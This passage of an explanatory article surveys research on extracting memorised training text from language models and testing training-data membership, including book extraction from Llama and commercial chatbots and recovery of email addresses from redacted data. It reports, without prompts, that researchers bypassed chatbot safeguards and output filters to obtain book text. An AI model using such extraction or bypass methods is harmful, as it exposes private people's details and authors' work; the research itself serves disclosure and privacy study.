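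The results can differ widely between books, as they do for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, who is suing Meta over its use of books in training. The table gives the share of each book that the researchers could extract at three levels of probability.

| Model | Book | p of at least 50% | p of at least 10% | p of at least 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
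| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 43.26% | 75.44% | 90.89% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.12% | 0.28% | 0.38% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 4.40% | 15.00% | 25.48% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.10% | 0.13% | 0.27% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.08% | 0.10% | 0.40% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.26% | 0.32% | 0.34% |

Llama 3.1 70B had also memorised *1984* almost entirely, but even the largest models had not memorised most of the books. The two Llama models are nearly the same size, so size does not explain the contrast between them. A book's fame is not enough either, since Pythia could reproduce hardly any of *Harry Potter*, but it matters a great deal within a model that memorises a lot. *Meta's Llama 3.1 can recall 42 percent of the first Harry Potter*, an Understanding AI news article about the study, reports that Llama 3.1 70B was far more likely to reproduce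 popular books than obscure ones. *Memorization* (2025), a separate study, extracted a close version of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* from Llama 3 and also found that extraction rates rose with popularity, probably because people repeatedly quote and copy famous books across the web.

The same models have low average extraction rates on Books3 as a whole, however the rates are measured. A low average is compatible with extensive memorisation of a few books. If all the books were equally long and a model yielded 90% of each of ten books and 0.4% of each of the others, the average over 200,000 books would be 0.404%, compared with 0.400% if it yielded 0.4% of every book. A random sample of 10,000 passages would more likely than not contain none from the ten books. Even an accurate average would therefore be of no use to a writer whose book was one of the ten.

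If a developer reports that its model reproduces less than 1% of sampled passages, Marta can infer that most web pages are probably safe, but somebody has to test her own page to find out whether it is. The model is less likely to reproduce her choir notice than *Harry Potter*, because the notice is on only a handful of sites and has far fewer copies. A high extraction rate for a famous book is also weak evidence about whether the model will reproduce a private person's information from the same training data.

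Percentages of 50-token endings also don't show whether anyone could get a readable book out of the model. Each ending in the table was prompted with 50 tokens of the real book, which someone without the book wouldn't have. Ordinary sampling is also unlikely to reproduce long passages. Even if every correct token has a probability of 0.9, the model would produce a 100-token stretch exactly fewer than three times in 100,000 tries.

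Cooper and colleagues therefore used beam search, which keeps only the several most probable partial texts at each step. If the most probable next token departs from the book, a partial text that follows the book can still be kept and become the most probable later. Given only the first line of chapter 1, Llama 3.1 70B produced a nearly word-for-word copy of the whole of *Harry Potter*. Beam search involves no randomness, so anyone who repeats the procedure with the same settings should get the same book.

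### Allowing for small edits

Requiring an exact match excludes some continuations that any reader would call copies, such as one that differs from the original only by a space after a dash. In their 2026 work on near-verbatim extraction, Cooper and colleagues therefore accepted any continuation that could be turned into the 50-token original by inserting, deleting or replacing at most five tokens. The near-verbatim probability of a passage is the sum of the probabilities of all accepted continuations.

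Llama 1 13B has a probability of 0.143 of producing one passage from *The Great Gatsby* exactly. Two close variants have probabilities of 0.148 and 0.067. Greedy decoding produces the variant with probability 0.148, so the greedy test with exact matching would count the passage as not extracted. The three probabilities add up to 0.358, and including further variants raises the total to at least 0.716.

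There are far too many variants to add up. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, more than a trillion texts differ from a 50-token original by no more than two replacements. Sampling from the model and counting the acceptable outputs is an alternative, but it requires many samples. If the probability of an acceptable output is 0.01, it takes about 300 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, and a reliable estimate of a probability of 0.001 takes around 100,000 samples per passage.

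Cooper and colleagues adapted beam search to this task. Their program keeps 20 partial texts. At each step, it extends each of them with its 40 most probable next tokens, which makes 800 candidates, and keeps the 20 most probable. After the last step, it keeps all 800 and adds up the probabilities of those within five edits of the original. The sum is a lower bound on the total probability of all such texts, since the search may have dropped some of them. The procedure takes about as much computation as generating 20 samples. A refined version also discards any partial text that can no longer end up within five edits, which often saves more time.

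This narrow search works because variants of a memorised passage consist almost entirely of tokens that the model ranks near the top, which are the ones the program searches. To have a total probability of at least 0.001, a 50-token continuation can depart from the model's most probable token at no more than nine steps, because each departure at least halves the probability and ten halvings bring it below 0.001. It can use a token from outside the top ten at no more than two steps.

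The near-verbatim test raised the extraction rate for OLMo 2 32B on the Wikipedia passages from 1.42% to 2.57%, more than four times the 0.61% found by the standard greedy test. Greedy decoding with the same allowance for edits found 1.62%. The researchers also ran the near-verbatim test on 5,000 passages from Wikipedia pages written after the model's training data ended, to check whether it was counting good guesses as memorised text. The rate stayed close to zero.

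Exact matching understates memorisation more in larger models, which also memorise more. In *The Great Gatsby*, allowing for edits added 76 memorised passages for Llama 2 7B and 1,606 for Llama 2 70B. For 1,289 of the 1,606, the model could not have produced the exact text, because at some step the correct token was not among the 40 from which it was sampling. Yet the differences were typically in spelling, punctuation and spacing, perhaps because the training data contained several editions of the book.

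For personal information, the gain from near-verbatim matching is harder to judge, because the measure treats a changed comma the same as a changed digit. If a model reproduces the choir's notice with a different dash, it exposes Marta's number, but the exact test misses it. The near-verbatim test would catch that copy, but it would also count one that gets a digit of the number wrong and so doesn't expose it. A study of leaked contact details would have to check the details separately from the sentence around them.

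### Models that do not write from left to right

All of these tests give the model the beginning of a text to continue. Diffusion language models, a newer design, start with some or all tokens blank and fill them in over several rounds, in any order. When Luo and colleagues gave them the usual kind of prompt, they leaked considerably less personal information than ordinary models of similar size. They were more likely to reproduce the training text exactly when they filled in the blanks over more rounds.

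Supplying only the beginning of a passage is a suitable test for ordinary models, but Wang and Asokan (2026) argue in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling* that it understates the risk from diffusion models. They split 50 tokens of context between the start and end of a passage and left the middle blank. This extracted up to three times as many passages as supplying the first 50 tokens.

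Wang and Asokan then considered an attacker who has a copy of the training data with the personal details blacked out, such as a redacted court release. Filling in only the blanks, the diffusion model LLaDA-8B recovered 40.5% of the email addresses. Llama 2 7B, an ordinary model, recovered 35.9% with greedy decoding from the preceding text. It did better than LLaDA when the attacker also used the text after the gap to choose among several guesses. Wang and Asokan had fine-tuned all the models for five passes over small data sets, because they had no access to the diffusion models' original training data. These percentages therefore apply to data that a company might add to a finished model, and the rates for the web text used in pretraining could be much lower.

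## Extracting training text from commercial chatbots

Researchers recovered a whole novel from Llama because they could run the model themselves and read every token's probability. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep their commercial models' weights private. Customers send prompts through a website or an API and get text back. They have little control over how the system picks tokens and usually can't see the probabilities, which rules out both beam search and the single-pass test of a known passage. They also don't know what the training data contain, so they can't be sure which passages to test or what to compare the output with.

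Unlike a base model, a chatbot treats the user's text as one side of a conversation, so it tends to answer an unfinished sentence instead of finishing it. When Nasr and colleagues asked ChatGPT to continue a passage that broke off just before the BBC's staff numbers, it replied with an apology and a note that the information they had given was incomplete. They showed by other means that it had memorised the passage. A chatbot may also refuse the request, or a filter may block the output after the model has produced it. So when a chatbot fails to reproduce a text, the model may still have memorised it.

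### Checking ChatGPT's output against the web

In 2023, Nasr and colleagues used a version of the standard prompts to collect 50 million tokens from gpt-3.5-turbo, the model they tested as ChatGPT. Only 0.02% of the tokens belonged to a 50-token string that matched web text exactly. By this measure, the usual one, ChatGPT seemed to leak less than any other model they tested. The rate was 0.031% for the smallest OPT model and 0.85% for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a sibling model that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions but not to converse. The researchers then found a way around the chat training that made ChatGPT produce text much as a base model does, and matches became about 150 times as frequent.

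The researchers did not have the training data, so they built a substitute to recognise training text. They combined four public collections of language-model training text, including the Pile, into nine terabytes of text. They then indexed every position in the combined collection, sorted alphabetically by the text that follows it. A program can look up a string in this index by halving the remaining entries with each comparison. The researchers counted an output as memorised if at least 50 consecutive tokens appeared word for word in the collection, excluding repetitive matches such as blank space and lists of numbers.

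The researchers set the 50-token threshold by checking how long coincidental matches can be. They compared news articles with an older collection of text and found no shared string longer than 25 tokens, apart from direct quotations. They doubled that length to be safe. A match doesn't prove that OpenAI used that copy of the text, but a model is very unlikely to produce 50 tokens of a real web page unless its training data contained them.

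This method misses any memorised text that is not in the researchers' nine-terabyte collection. To estimate how much it missed, they searched Google by hand for pieces of 494 outputs. They found 150 of them on the web and 70 in their own collection. Part of the difference may be because the manual search also accepted nearly exact matches.

Nasr and colleagues spent $200 on queries and extracted more than 10,000 distinct memorised passages, the longest over 4,000 characters. The passages included poems, computer code, abstracts of research papers and some people's contact details.

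The next step was to estimate how much more the model could have produced. Ecologists count the fish in a lake by marking one catch, releasing it and seeing how many marked fish turn up in the next. That works only if all the fish are equally easy to catch, and a model produces some memorised passages far more often than others. The researchers therefore used the Good–Turing method, which in its simplest form is

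probability that the next memorised output is new ≈ passages seen exactly once / memorised outputs seen so far.

If 1,000 memorised outputs include 800 passages that came up only once, the next memorised output has about an 80% chance of being new. Over 93% of the memorised passages from ChatGPT had come up only once, so further queries would mostly have produced new ones. By simulating those queries, the researchers estimated that ChatGPT had memorised at least 1.5 million distinct 50-token sequences. These sequences overlap (a 60-token passage contains 11 of them), so they amount to much less text than 1.5 million separate passages would.

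Nasr and colleagues considered this estimate far too low. When they tried the method on the largest GPT-Neo model, it became reliable only after about 500 million extracted examples. If new passages become rarer as slowly for ChatGPT as they did for GPT-Neo, the total would be hundreds of millions of sequences, or about a gigabyte of text. Unlike the 10,000 passages, which were counted directly, the gigabyte estimate depends on this untested assumption.

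The researchers told OpenAI about the flaw 90 days before publishing and knew of no other commercial model on which the same method worked. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025), the conference version of the study, describes two methods and reports recovering thousands of training examples.

### Books from four commercial models

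The ChatGPT study collected whatever memorised text came out. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested whether particular long texts could be recovered from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 in August and September 2025.

In the first phase, the researchers gave the model a few words from the start of a book and asked it to continue. They moved to the second phase only if the reply reproduced at least 60% of the true continuation in one unbroken stretch. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied, but the researchers had to bypass the safeguards of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1. In the second phase, they repeatedly asked the model for more without giving it any more of the book's text. They stopped when the model refused or reached the end, or when they had made a set number of requests. In some runs, they also got past filters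 on the output.

The result is a long text that may follow the book for a while, wander off and return to it. To measure how much of the book is in there, a program first finds runs of words that appear in the same order in both texts. It joins runs separated by no more than two words and discards anything shorter than 20 words. Then it joins the remaining passages across gaps of up to ten words and discards any with fewer than 100 matching words. The score is

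near-verbatim recall = matching words in the remaining passages / words in the book.

GPT-4.1, for example, reproduced about 3,200 of the roughly 80,000 words in *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, a recall of 4.0%. This measure tends to underestimate how much a model reproduced, because it ignores the words in the gaps and can miss passages produced out of order. The researchers chose a high minimum of 100 words because they did not know the training data and had to exclude chance resemblances. As a further check, they tested a novel published in July 2025, after the training data of all four models ended, and none of the models got past the first phase.

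The table gives the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, with the cost of the second phase.

| Model | Safeguards bypassed in the first phase? | Near-verbatim recall | Longest passage, in words | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Yes | 95.8% | 6,658 | $119.97 |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | 4.0% | 821 | $1.37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 76.8% | 9,070 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | No | 70.3% | 6,337 | $8.16 |

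The paper's appendix lists slightly lower recall for the same book: 92.3%, 3.9%, 74.0% and 69.0%. The differences are too small to change the conclusion that three of the four models could reproduce most of the novel.

Readers cannot use these percentages to rank the models by how much they have memorised, because Ahmed and colleagues chose different settings for each model, such as reply length, to get as much text as they could. Most results come from a single run, and in further tests on Gemini 2.5 Pro, recall varied considerably with the settings. GPT-4.1's figure is low mainly because the model stopped complying at the end of the first chapter. It reproduced more of the book under a more intensive procedure, which gave the model more of the book's text.

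*Harry Potter* was also an unusually productive choice. Ahmed and colleagues tried eleven books still in copyright in the United States and two that were not, and most runs yielded 10% or less of the book. In the main runs, *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* was the only in-copyright book for which Gemini 2.5 Pro or Grok 3 exceeded 10%, and GPT-4.1 stayed below 10% for every book. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also reproduced nearly all of *1984*, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*, and about 70% of *The Hobbit*, but only 0.1% of *Catch-22*. *How much do open-weight LLMs memorize specific books?* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) found similar variation across 200 books in open models. Ahmed and colleagues had mostly picked books that Llama 3.1 70B was known to have memorised heavily, so a random selection would probably have yielded less.

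Grok 3's recall for *A Game of Thrones* was only 1.3%, but that is still about 3,700 words. The same measure would give a chatbot a score of zero for perfectly reproducing a 30-word notice with Marta Lindqvist's telephone number, because it only counts passages of at least 100 words. The 50-token rule in the ChatGPT study would probably miss the notice too, unless the model also reproduced some of the page around it. Both thresholds make it very likely that the extracted text is training data, but they miss the short strings that often matter most for privacy.

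Ahmed and colleagues notified all four providers on 9 September 2025, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI acknowledged the message. By the end of November, Anthropic no longer offered Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its chat interface, though the researchers do not say their findings were the reason. When the 90-day waiting period ended on 9 December, their procedure still worked on some of the systems. Newer models have since superseded all four tested models and may have different training data and safeguards, so the same test on a current chatbot could give higher or lower figures.

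### Withheld text and absent text

Discoverable extraction, the standard test, can miss most of the text a chatbot has memorised. In the ChatGPT study, Nasr and colleagues took the 1,000 longest memorised passages they had extracted from ChatGPT, gave the same model each passage without its last 50 tokens, and asked for the rest. The model completed only 3.5% of them exactly and came close on another 4%, although it had already produced all of them word for word under other conditions.

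When Nasr and colleagues gave the same openings to gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, it completed 75% of them exactly. OpenAI had probably given the two models different further training, so the passages they share most likely come from pretraining. Training the chatbot to converse changed when it would produce those passages but evidently left most of them in the weights. Nasr and colleagues suggest that the further training is too short, compared with pretraining, to remove much of what a model has memorised.

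Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, also found that fine-tuning can bring back book text that a chatbot otherwise withholds, including single passages of more than 460 words. Their finding that models reproduced up to 85–90% of some books is weaker evidence. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, accepts the long passages as genuine but objects that the percentage counts matches of only five words. A model could produce those by chance, or by rearranging words from the detailed plot summaries in the prompts. Cooper, who co-authored the ChatGPT study and the study of the four commercial models, also notes that nobody ran the procedure on books published after the models' training data ended.

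Liu and colleagues' breakdown partly supports this objection. In their tests on authors whose books they had not used for fine-tuning, 77% of the words counted as reproduced were in matches of five to nine words. The evidence is much stronger for a few books. With GPT-4o, matches of more than 50 words covered 69% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline*, and chance can't plausibly explain matches that long.

The long passages show that refusing to output a text does not remove it from the weights. Whether a text is withheld or absent also matters in court, where more than a hundred pending lawsuits allege infringement by generative AI, according to *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*.

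A refusal doesn't show that the text is in the weights, either. A chatbot can refuse to continue a novel that was never in its training data, because it may be responding to the kind of request. Outsiders often can't tell whether a chatbot has memorised the text it refuses to continue, but the developer has the training data and the base model and can run the standard test before chat training begins. Marta would have to rely on the developer to find out whether a chatbot has memorised her number.

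## Testing whether a text was in the training data

Someone who can read a model's probabilities may be able to test whether a text was in its training data without the developer's help. The text was probably in the data if the model gives it a higher probability than it would have without training on it. That second probability is hard to estimate because an outsider has no copy of the model trained without the text. Membership inference usually estimates it by training other models. A newer method from extraction research compares the text's probability with those of similar texts that cannot have been in the training data.

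### Shadow models

Researchers call a text a member if it was in the training data and a non-member if it was not. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) attacked classifiers that Google and Amazon trained for customers on data the customers uploaded. An outsider could submit a record and get back a probability for each label, but could not see the model or its training data.

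Models often give more confident answers on records from their training data. To learn what this difference looked like, the researchers trained "shadow models" on similar data to imitate the target. They chose this data themselves, so they knew which records were "members" of each shadow model's training set. They then trained another classifier to tell the shadow models' answers on members from their answers on non-members, and applied it to the target's answers. For models trained on 10,000 shopping records, the median accuracy was 94% on Google's service and 74% on Amazon's, compared with 50% for guessing. On Texas hospital records it was over 70%.

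Shokri and colleagues asked only what a model reveals about the people in its training data beyond what it reveals about everyone else. They explain that if a model has learned a link between people's visible features and a disease, anyone can use it to draw conclusions about people who were never in the data, and that no useful model can avoid this. Restricting the question made the problem tractable, but it also left cases like saltmarsh's outside their definition.

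### The likelihood-ratio attack

The simplest membership test classifies a text as training data if the model's loss on it is low. But loss also depends on how easy the text is to predict. A model may have a low loss on a standard licence notice even if it never saw that copy, and a high loss on an odd poem it was trained on. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) tried the loss test on an image classifier and found that it was right about 60% of the time overall, but only 48% of the time among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, where it should have been most reliable.

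Their own method, the likelihood-ratio attack or LiRA, judges each example by a standard of its own. Applied to a text, it works as follows:

1. Train many reference models (another name for shadow models) on random selections of similar data, so that half of them see the text and half do not.
2. Record each reference model's score for the text, for instance its loss.
3. Fit one bell curve to the scores from the models that saw the text and another to the scores from the models that did not.
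4. Get the target model's score for the text and compare the heights of the two curves at that point:

Λ = p(score | trained with the text) / p(score | trained without it).

If Λ is above a chosen threshold, the attacker concludes that the text is a member.

Suppose the reference models trained on a text have an average loss of 2.8 on it and the others have an average of 3.0, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each group. If the target model's loss is 2.75, Λ is about 20, which is good evidence of membership. For a more predictable text, the two averages might be 2.5 and 2.7. The same loss of 2.75 would then give a Λ of about 1/20, which is evidence against membership.

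LiRA takes a lot of computation because the attacker has to train many reference models. Carlini and colleagues used 256 in most of their experiments. An "offline" version needs less computation. It uses only reference models that were not trained on the text and measures how unusual the target model's score would be among theirs, so the attacker doesn't have to train new models for each new text. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) reports that, among attacks that need only a model's outputs, researchers still widely regard LiRA as the best at very low false-positive rates.

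### What AUC measures

The result of any such test depends on the threshold. A more lenient threshold correctly flags more members (a higher true-positive rate) but also wrongly flags more non-members (a higher false-positive rate). Plotting the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate at every threshold gives a curve, and the area under it (AUC) equals the probability that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1.

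Carlini and colleagues object to judging attacks by such averages. They compare two imaginary attacks. One identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses about the rest, while the other is right 50.05% of the time about everybody. Both have the same average accuracy, but only the first threatens anyone's privacy. They therefore recommend reporting what share of members an attack finds at a very low false-positive rate. At a rate of 0.1%, LiRA found 8.4% of the members on a standard set of small photographs, while the best earlier attack found 2.2%. On a small GPT-2 model that had gone through its training text 20 times, LiRA found 1.4%, only slightly more than the 1.1% an earlier method found.

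### Benchmarks that needed no model

Most researchers could not train hundreds of large language models, so they looked for scores they could compute from the target model alone. Some used the loss, or the loss divided by the size of the text after zlib compression. Another score, Min-K%, averages the log-probabilities of only the least probable tokens, on the theory that unseen text contains more very improbable tokens. Several papers reported AUCs of around 0.8.

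Testing such scores requires texts known to be in the training data (members) and texts known not to be (non-members). A widely used benchmark, WikiMIA, took Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as members and articles from after 2023 as non-members. The two groups therefore also differ by date, and an article about a 2023 election is easy to recognise as recent. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Das and colleagues built a classifier that only counted words and had no access to any language model. It found 94.7% of the members at a false-positive rate of 5%, far more than the best attack proposed on that benchmark. An attack that does well on WikiMIA may therefore be detecting dates rather than membership. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) lists eight earlier benchmarks, four of which separate members from non-members by date.

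Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, avoided the date problem by taking members from the training portion of the Pile and non-members from its test portion. They ran five attacks on Pythia models with up to 12 billion weights. The AUC stayed below 0.6 for every kind of text except computer code from GitHub, where it reached about 0.72. They think the scores were low partly because a model retains little of any single passage when it is trained on an enormous collection about once. The attacks worked better on models trained with more passes over their data.

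The other cause they found is overlap. On average, about a third of the seven-word sequences in the Wikipedia non-members also occurred somewhere in the training data, so the model had in effect seen parts of them. The line between members and non-members is also unclear when a member is reworded. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) points out that a lightly reworded member may keep its sensitive information without matching the original string. When Duan and colleagues changed a tiny fraction of the tokens in members, the attacks confidently classified the results as non-members. This can be the wrong answer for privacy, as it would be for a reworded copy of the choir's notice that still included Marta Lindqvist's number.

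Duan and colleagues' own benchmark was also flawed. To reduce overlap, they discarded non-members that shared too much text with the training data, but they could not clean the members in the same way, so repeated passages remained more common among the members. Wang and colleagues cite a finding that a word-counting classifier reaches an AUC of 0.86 on some parts of this benchmark.

Wang and colleagues' solution uses the order of training. Pythia's developers shuffled the training text and saved copies of the model during training. The text that a saved copy had already been trained on should therefore differ only by chance from the text that came later. The word counters scored about 0.5 on this comparison, as expected if the two sets of text are alike. Six published attacks also scored about 0.5, and none did significantly better than chance on models with up to 2.8 billion weights. This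 cleaner test supports Duan and colleagues' conclusion.

Shi and colleagues instead matched members and non-members for quality, date and vocabulary. Of 15 attacks that need no labelled examples, the old zlib comparison did best, with an average AUC of 0.68, and much of its success came from sets of curated mathematics problems. When they deliberately mismatched members and non-members, some AUCs changed by up to 0.42. A shift of that size could raise an attack's AUC from 0.5, which is chance, to 0.92 without any change in the model.

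### Strong attacks on language models

The attacks may have failed because models retain too little of each text, or because the attackers had left out the reference models that make LiRA strong. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these explanations in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. They trained more than 4,000 GPT-2-style models, with 10 million to 1 billion weights, on web text from C4. Each attack used 128 reference models.

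When the target model was trained for one pass on about 20 tokens per weight, a common rule for using a training budget efficiently, LiRA beat chance at every model size, but its AUC never reached 0.7. The AUC was highest, at 0.699, for a model with 85 million weights, and only 0.553 for the largest model. Higher scores required unusual training. Training a model with 44 million weights on half the data twice, instead of all of it once, raised the AUC from 0.620 to 0.744. Training another model for ten passes raised it from 0.573 to 0.797. Reference models therefore help, but only to a limited extent if the target has trained on each text only once.

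Membership inference and extraction also picked out different texts. Of the 1,000 texts with the highest LiRA scores for a model with 140 million weights, 713 were in the training data. Hayes and colleagues calculated that even the easiest of these to extract would have taken about 230,000 tries for a 90% chance of success. LiRA can evidently detect that a text was in the training data even when the model would almost never output it.

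The ceiling of 0.7 is specific to those experiments. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, came close to the ideal comparison, which is between the same model trained with and without a text. They used OLMo 2 1B because its developer, the Allen Institute for AI, has published the training data, their order and intermediate versions of the model. They repeated the last 50 billion tokens of its main training, inserting some new documents and keeping nearly everything else the same. The institute's own model served as the version trained without those documents.

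The researchers chose the documents in 7,814 pairs, matched for source, length and how well the model predicted them beforehand. A coin flip decided which document in each pair went into the training data. The pairing was necessary because training on research papers also made other research papers more predictable. Loss on the left-out papers fell by 0.042 per token, and including a paper lowered its own loss by only a further 0.023. Someone who only compared the two models could easily have mistaken a left-out paper for one in the training data.

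For documents inserted once, comparing the two models gave an AUC of 0.767. No real attacker would have such a perfect reference, but a reference model trained on the same data in a different order did nearly as well, with an AUC of 0.745. Attacks without a reference model scored between 0.517 and 0.566.

A test with an AUC of 0.767 is still little help in judging an individual document. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the test found 3.8% of the members. If someone applied it to 100,000 documents, of which 200 were in the training data, it would flag about 8 members and about 1,000 non-members, so more than 99% of the flags would be wrong. With a separate threshold for each source, however, the test found 52% of the inserted posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. Repetition also helped, as it does in extraction. The test found 79% of the research papers inserted eight times,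 though this figure is based on only about 100 pairs.

The evidence is much stronger for collections of documents. With 13 matched pairs and the ideal reference, Banaei and colleagues had an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on one document of each pair, at the usual 5% significance level. With an earlier published version of the model as the reference, they needed 87 pairs. Similarly, *Scaling Up Membership Inference* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2024) argues that membership inference works on large models only when one tests many documents together. A newspaper with thousands of articles may therefore be able to show that a model was trained on them, if it also has comparable articles that the model never saw, but Marta probably could not, because she has only one short notice.

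### Near-perfect scores in 2026

Two papers from 2026 report much higher figures. In *G-Drift MIA*, Ranjan, Grover and colleagues (2026) adjust the model's weights slightly to make a text less probable, and measure how the model's internal calculations change. They report AUCs from 0.90 to 0.9998. Before testing, however, they fine-tuned each model on the members to make it memorise them, so the scores are weak evidence of how well the method detects text from pretraining.

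The comparison also has a version of the old flaw, because the members and non-members differed in more than whether the model had trained on them. The members were questions with correct answers. The non-members were either questions about events after the model's training or questions with plausible but false answers. Any model that has learned some geography will give "Paris" a higher probability than "Lyon" as the capital of France, whether or not that question was in the fine-tuning data. None of the six rival methods works from the text alone, so it is unclear how much of the score comes from such differences. The adjustment itself added little. On WikiMIA questions, Llama's AUC fell only from 0.960 to 0.950 when the researchers removed every measurement taken after the adjustment.

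Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026), in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, made a fairer comparison by drawing members and non-members from the same collections. Their method uses only the positions where the fine-tuned model's top-ranked token is wrong. It measures how much the correct token's log-probability at each of these positions rose or fell from the original model to the fine-tuned one, then divides the total increase by the total decrease. A high ratio suggests that fine-tuning pushed the model towards this particular text.

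On a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on Wikipedia articles, the AUC was 0.98, and the method found 66.3% of the members at a false-positive rate of 1%. This is good evidence that fine-tuning can expose a company's data. It does not contradict Hayes and colleagues, who studied pretraining. Fine-tuning made three passes over a small dataset, and the attacker had the original model as a nearly ideal reference. The fine-tuning method also affected the result. On a set of news articles, the share of members found fell from 82.6% to 1.5% when Ilić and colleagues trained a LoRA adapter instead of all of GPT-2's weights.

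### When reproduced text is evidence of memorisation

Extraction tests also need a comparison with texts from outside the training data, because a chatbot can produce a text it hasn't memorised if the user types it in and adds "repeat after me". In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper and colleagues gave this instruction to the chatbot version of OLMo 2 32B with 3,000 passages from its training data and 3,000 others. It repeated both kinds at the same rate. Someone who had tried only the training passages could have reported this repetition as evidence of memorisation.

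A published method has a similar weakness. It searches for a prompt that makes the model output a chosen sentence, and counts the sentence as memorised if the prompt is shorter than the sentence. With Llama 2 13B, it found a short enough prompt for a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky about the shots you don't take. Cooper and colleagues also found one for a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made during the 2026 NBA finals, long after the model was trained.

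Their remedy is to run the same procedure on controls, which are texts that the model cannot have seen but that resemble the candidate in source, format and length. Each text gets a score, such as the probability that the model continues its opening correctly. With N controls, the conformal p-value of the candidate is

p = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high as the candidate) / (N + 1).

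A researcher can compare a candidate passage from a Wikipedia article with 99 similar passages from articles written after the model's training data ended. If none of the 99 scores as high as the candidate, p = 1/100 = 0.01. If four do, p = 5/100 = 0.05. If the candidate was not in the training data, it would be one more text of the same kind, equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it would come first one time in 100. A researcher who claims memorisation only when p is at most 0.01 therefore accepts a false-positive rate of 1%. A rate of 0.1% requires at least 999 controls.

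The formula needs no special rule for "repeat after me" prompts. The controls score as high as the candidate, so p is large and the researcher makes no claim. As with any failed extraction, a large p does not show that the text is absent from the weights. The false-positive rate applies to each candidate separately, so someone who tests 10,000 unseen passages at the 1% level should expect about 100 false claims.

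Cooper and colleagues applied the comparison to the standard extraction test, using 5,000 Wikipedia passages from OLMo 2 32B's training data and 5,000 later ones. With 10-token endings, the model completed 7.54% of the training passages and about 1.84% of the unseen ones, the ratio of roughly 24% mentioned earlier. With 50-token endings, it completed 0.74% of the training passages, and the floor set by unseen text was 0.04%. That floor came from a single passage, which on inspection was not really new to the model.

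Longer endings therefore produce fewer successes but better evidence. When Cooper and colleagues allowed a false-positive rate of about 0.1% and subtracted it from the results, they could classify 2.64% of the training passages as memorised using 50-token endings, but only 1.06% using 10-token endings. This makes it harder to show that a model has memorised short pieces of personal information, such as telephone numbers. Ten random digits are harder to guess than ten tokens of encyclopedia prose, but a researcher would still need to test comparable numbers that were not in the training data to show how hard.

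### The objection from near-duplicates

Other researchers doubt that extracting a text from a model proves the text was in its training data. According to Cooper and colleagues, Liu and colleagues (not the Liu who led the study that fine-tuned chatbots on books) argue in a 2025 paper that models can complete real text word for word without explicit training on it. Morris and colleagues, who measured how many bits a model can hold, draw a similar conclusion about extraction.

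Cooper and colleagues reply that this work treats texts as unseen when the training data still contained near-duplicates of them. Deleting every exact copy of a passage leaves any copy that differs by a comma, and the model can learn the passage from that one. They therefore count a text as a member if the training data contains anything within a stated number of edits of it. They add that the objection would be too strong even without near-duplicates, because a model may well complete some unseen text, and the controls are meant to measure how often it does.

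The reply is a convincing defence of extraction, but it narrows what an extraction can prove. A model that reproduces the choir's notice was almost certainly trained on some version of it, but the test can't show whether that version came from the choir's page or a listings site. The source makes no difference to Marta, since strangers can get her number either way, but it matters a great deal to somebody who needs to prove that a company copied one particular page.

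The controls are another weak point, as they were for membership inference. Later Wikipedia articles may differ from earlier ones in subject and style, the same problem that undermined WikiMIA. A small mismatch matters less here because the gap at 50 tokens is wide (0.74% against 0.04%), but it could matter for passages near the threshold.

### Memorised text that nobody could extract

The conformal test does not apply to a single book, because there is no large set of interchangeable texts to sample from. Cooper and colleagues instead compared books from Llama 3.1 70B's training data with newer books by the same authors, published after the data's cutoff. They moved a window through each book, gave the model 50 tokens at a time and computed the probability it assigned to the next 50. They used the highest probability in the newer book as the threshold for the older one. They first had to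 remove quotations from the newer books. For example, *Sunrise on the Reaping*, the control for *The Hunger Games*, repeatedly quotes Poe's "The Raven", which the model had surely seen.

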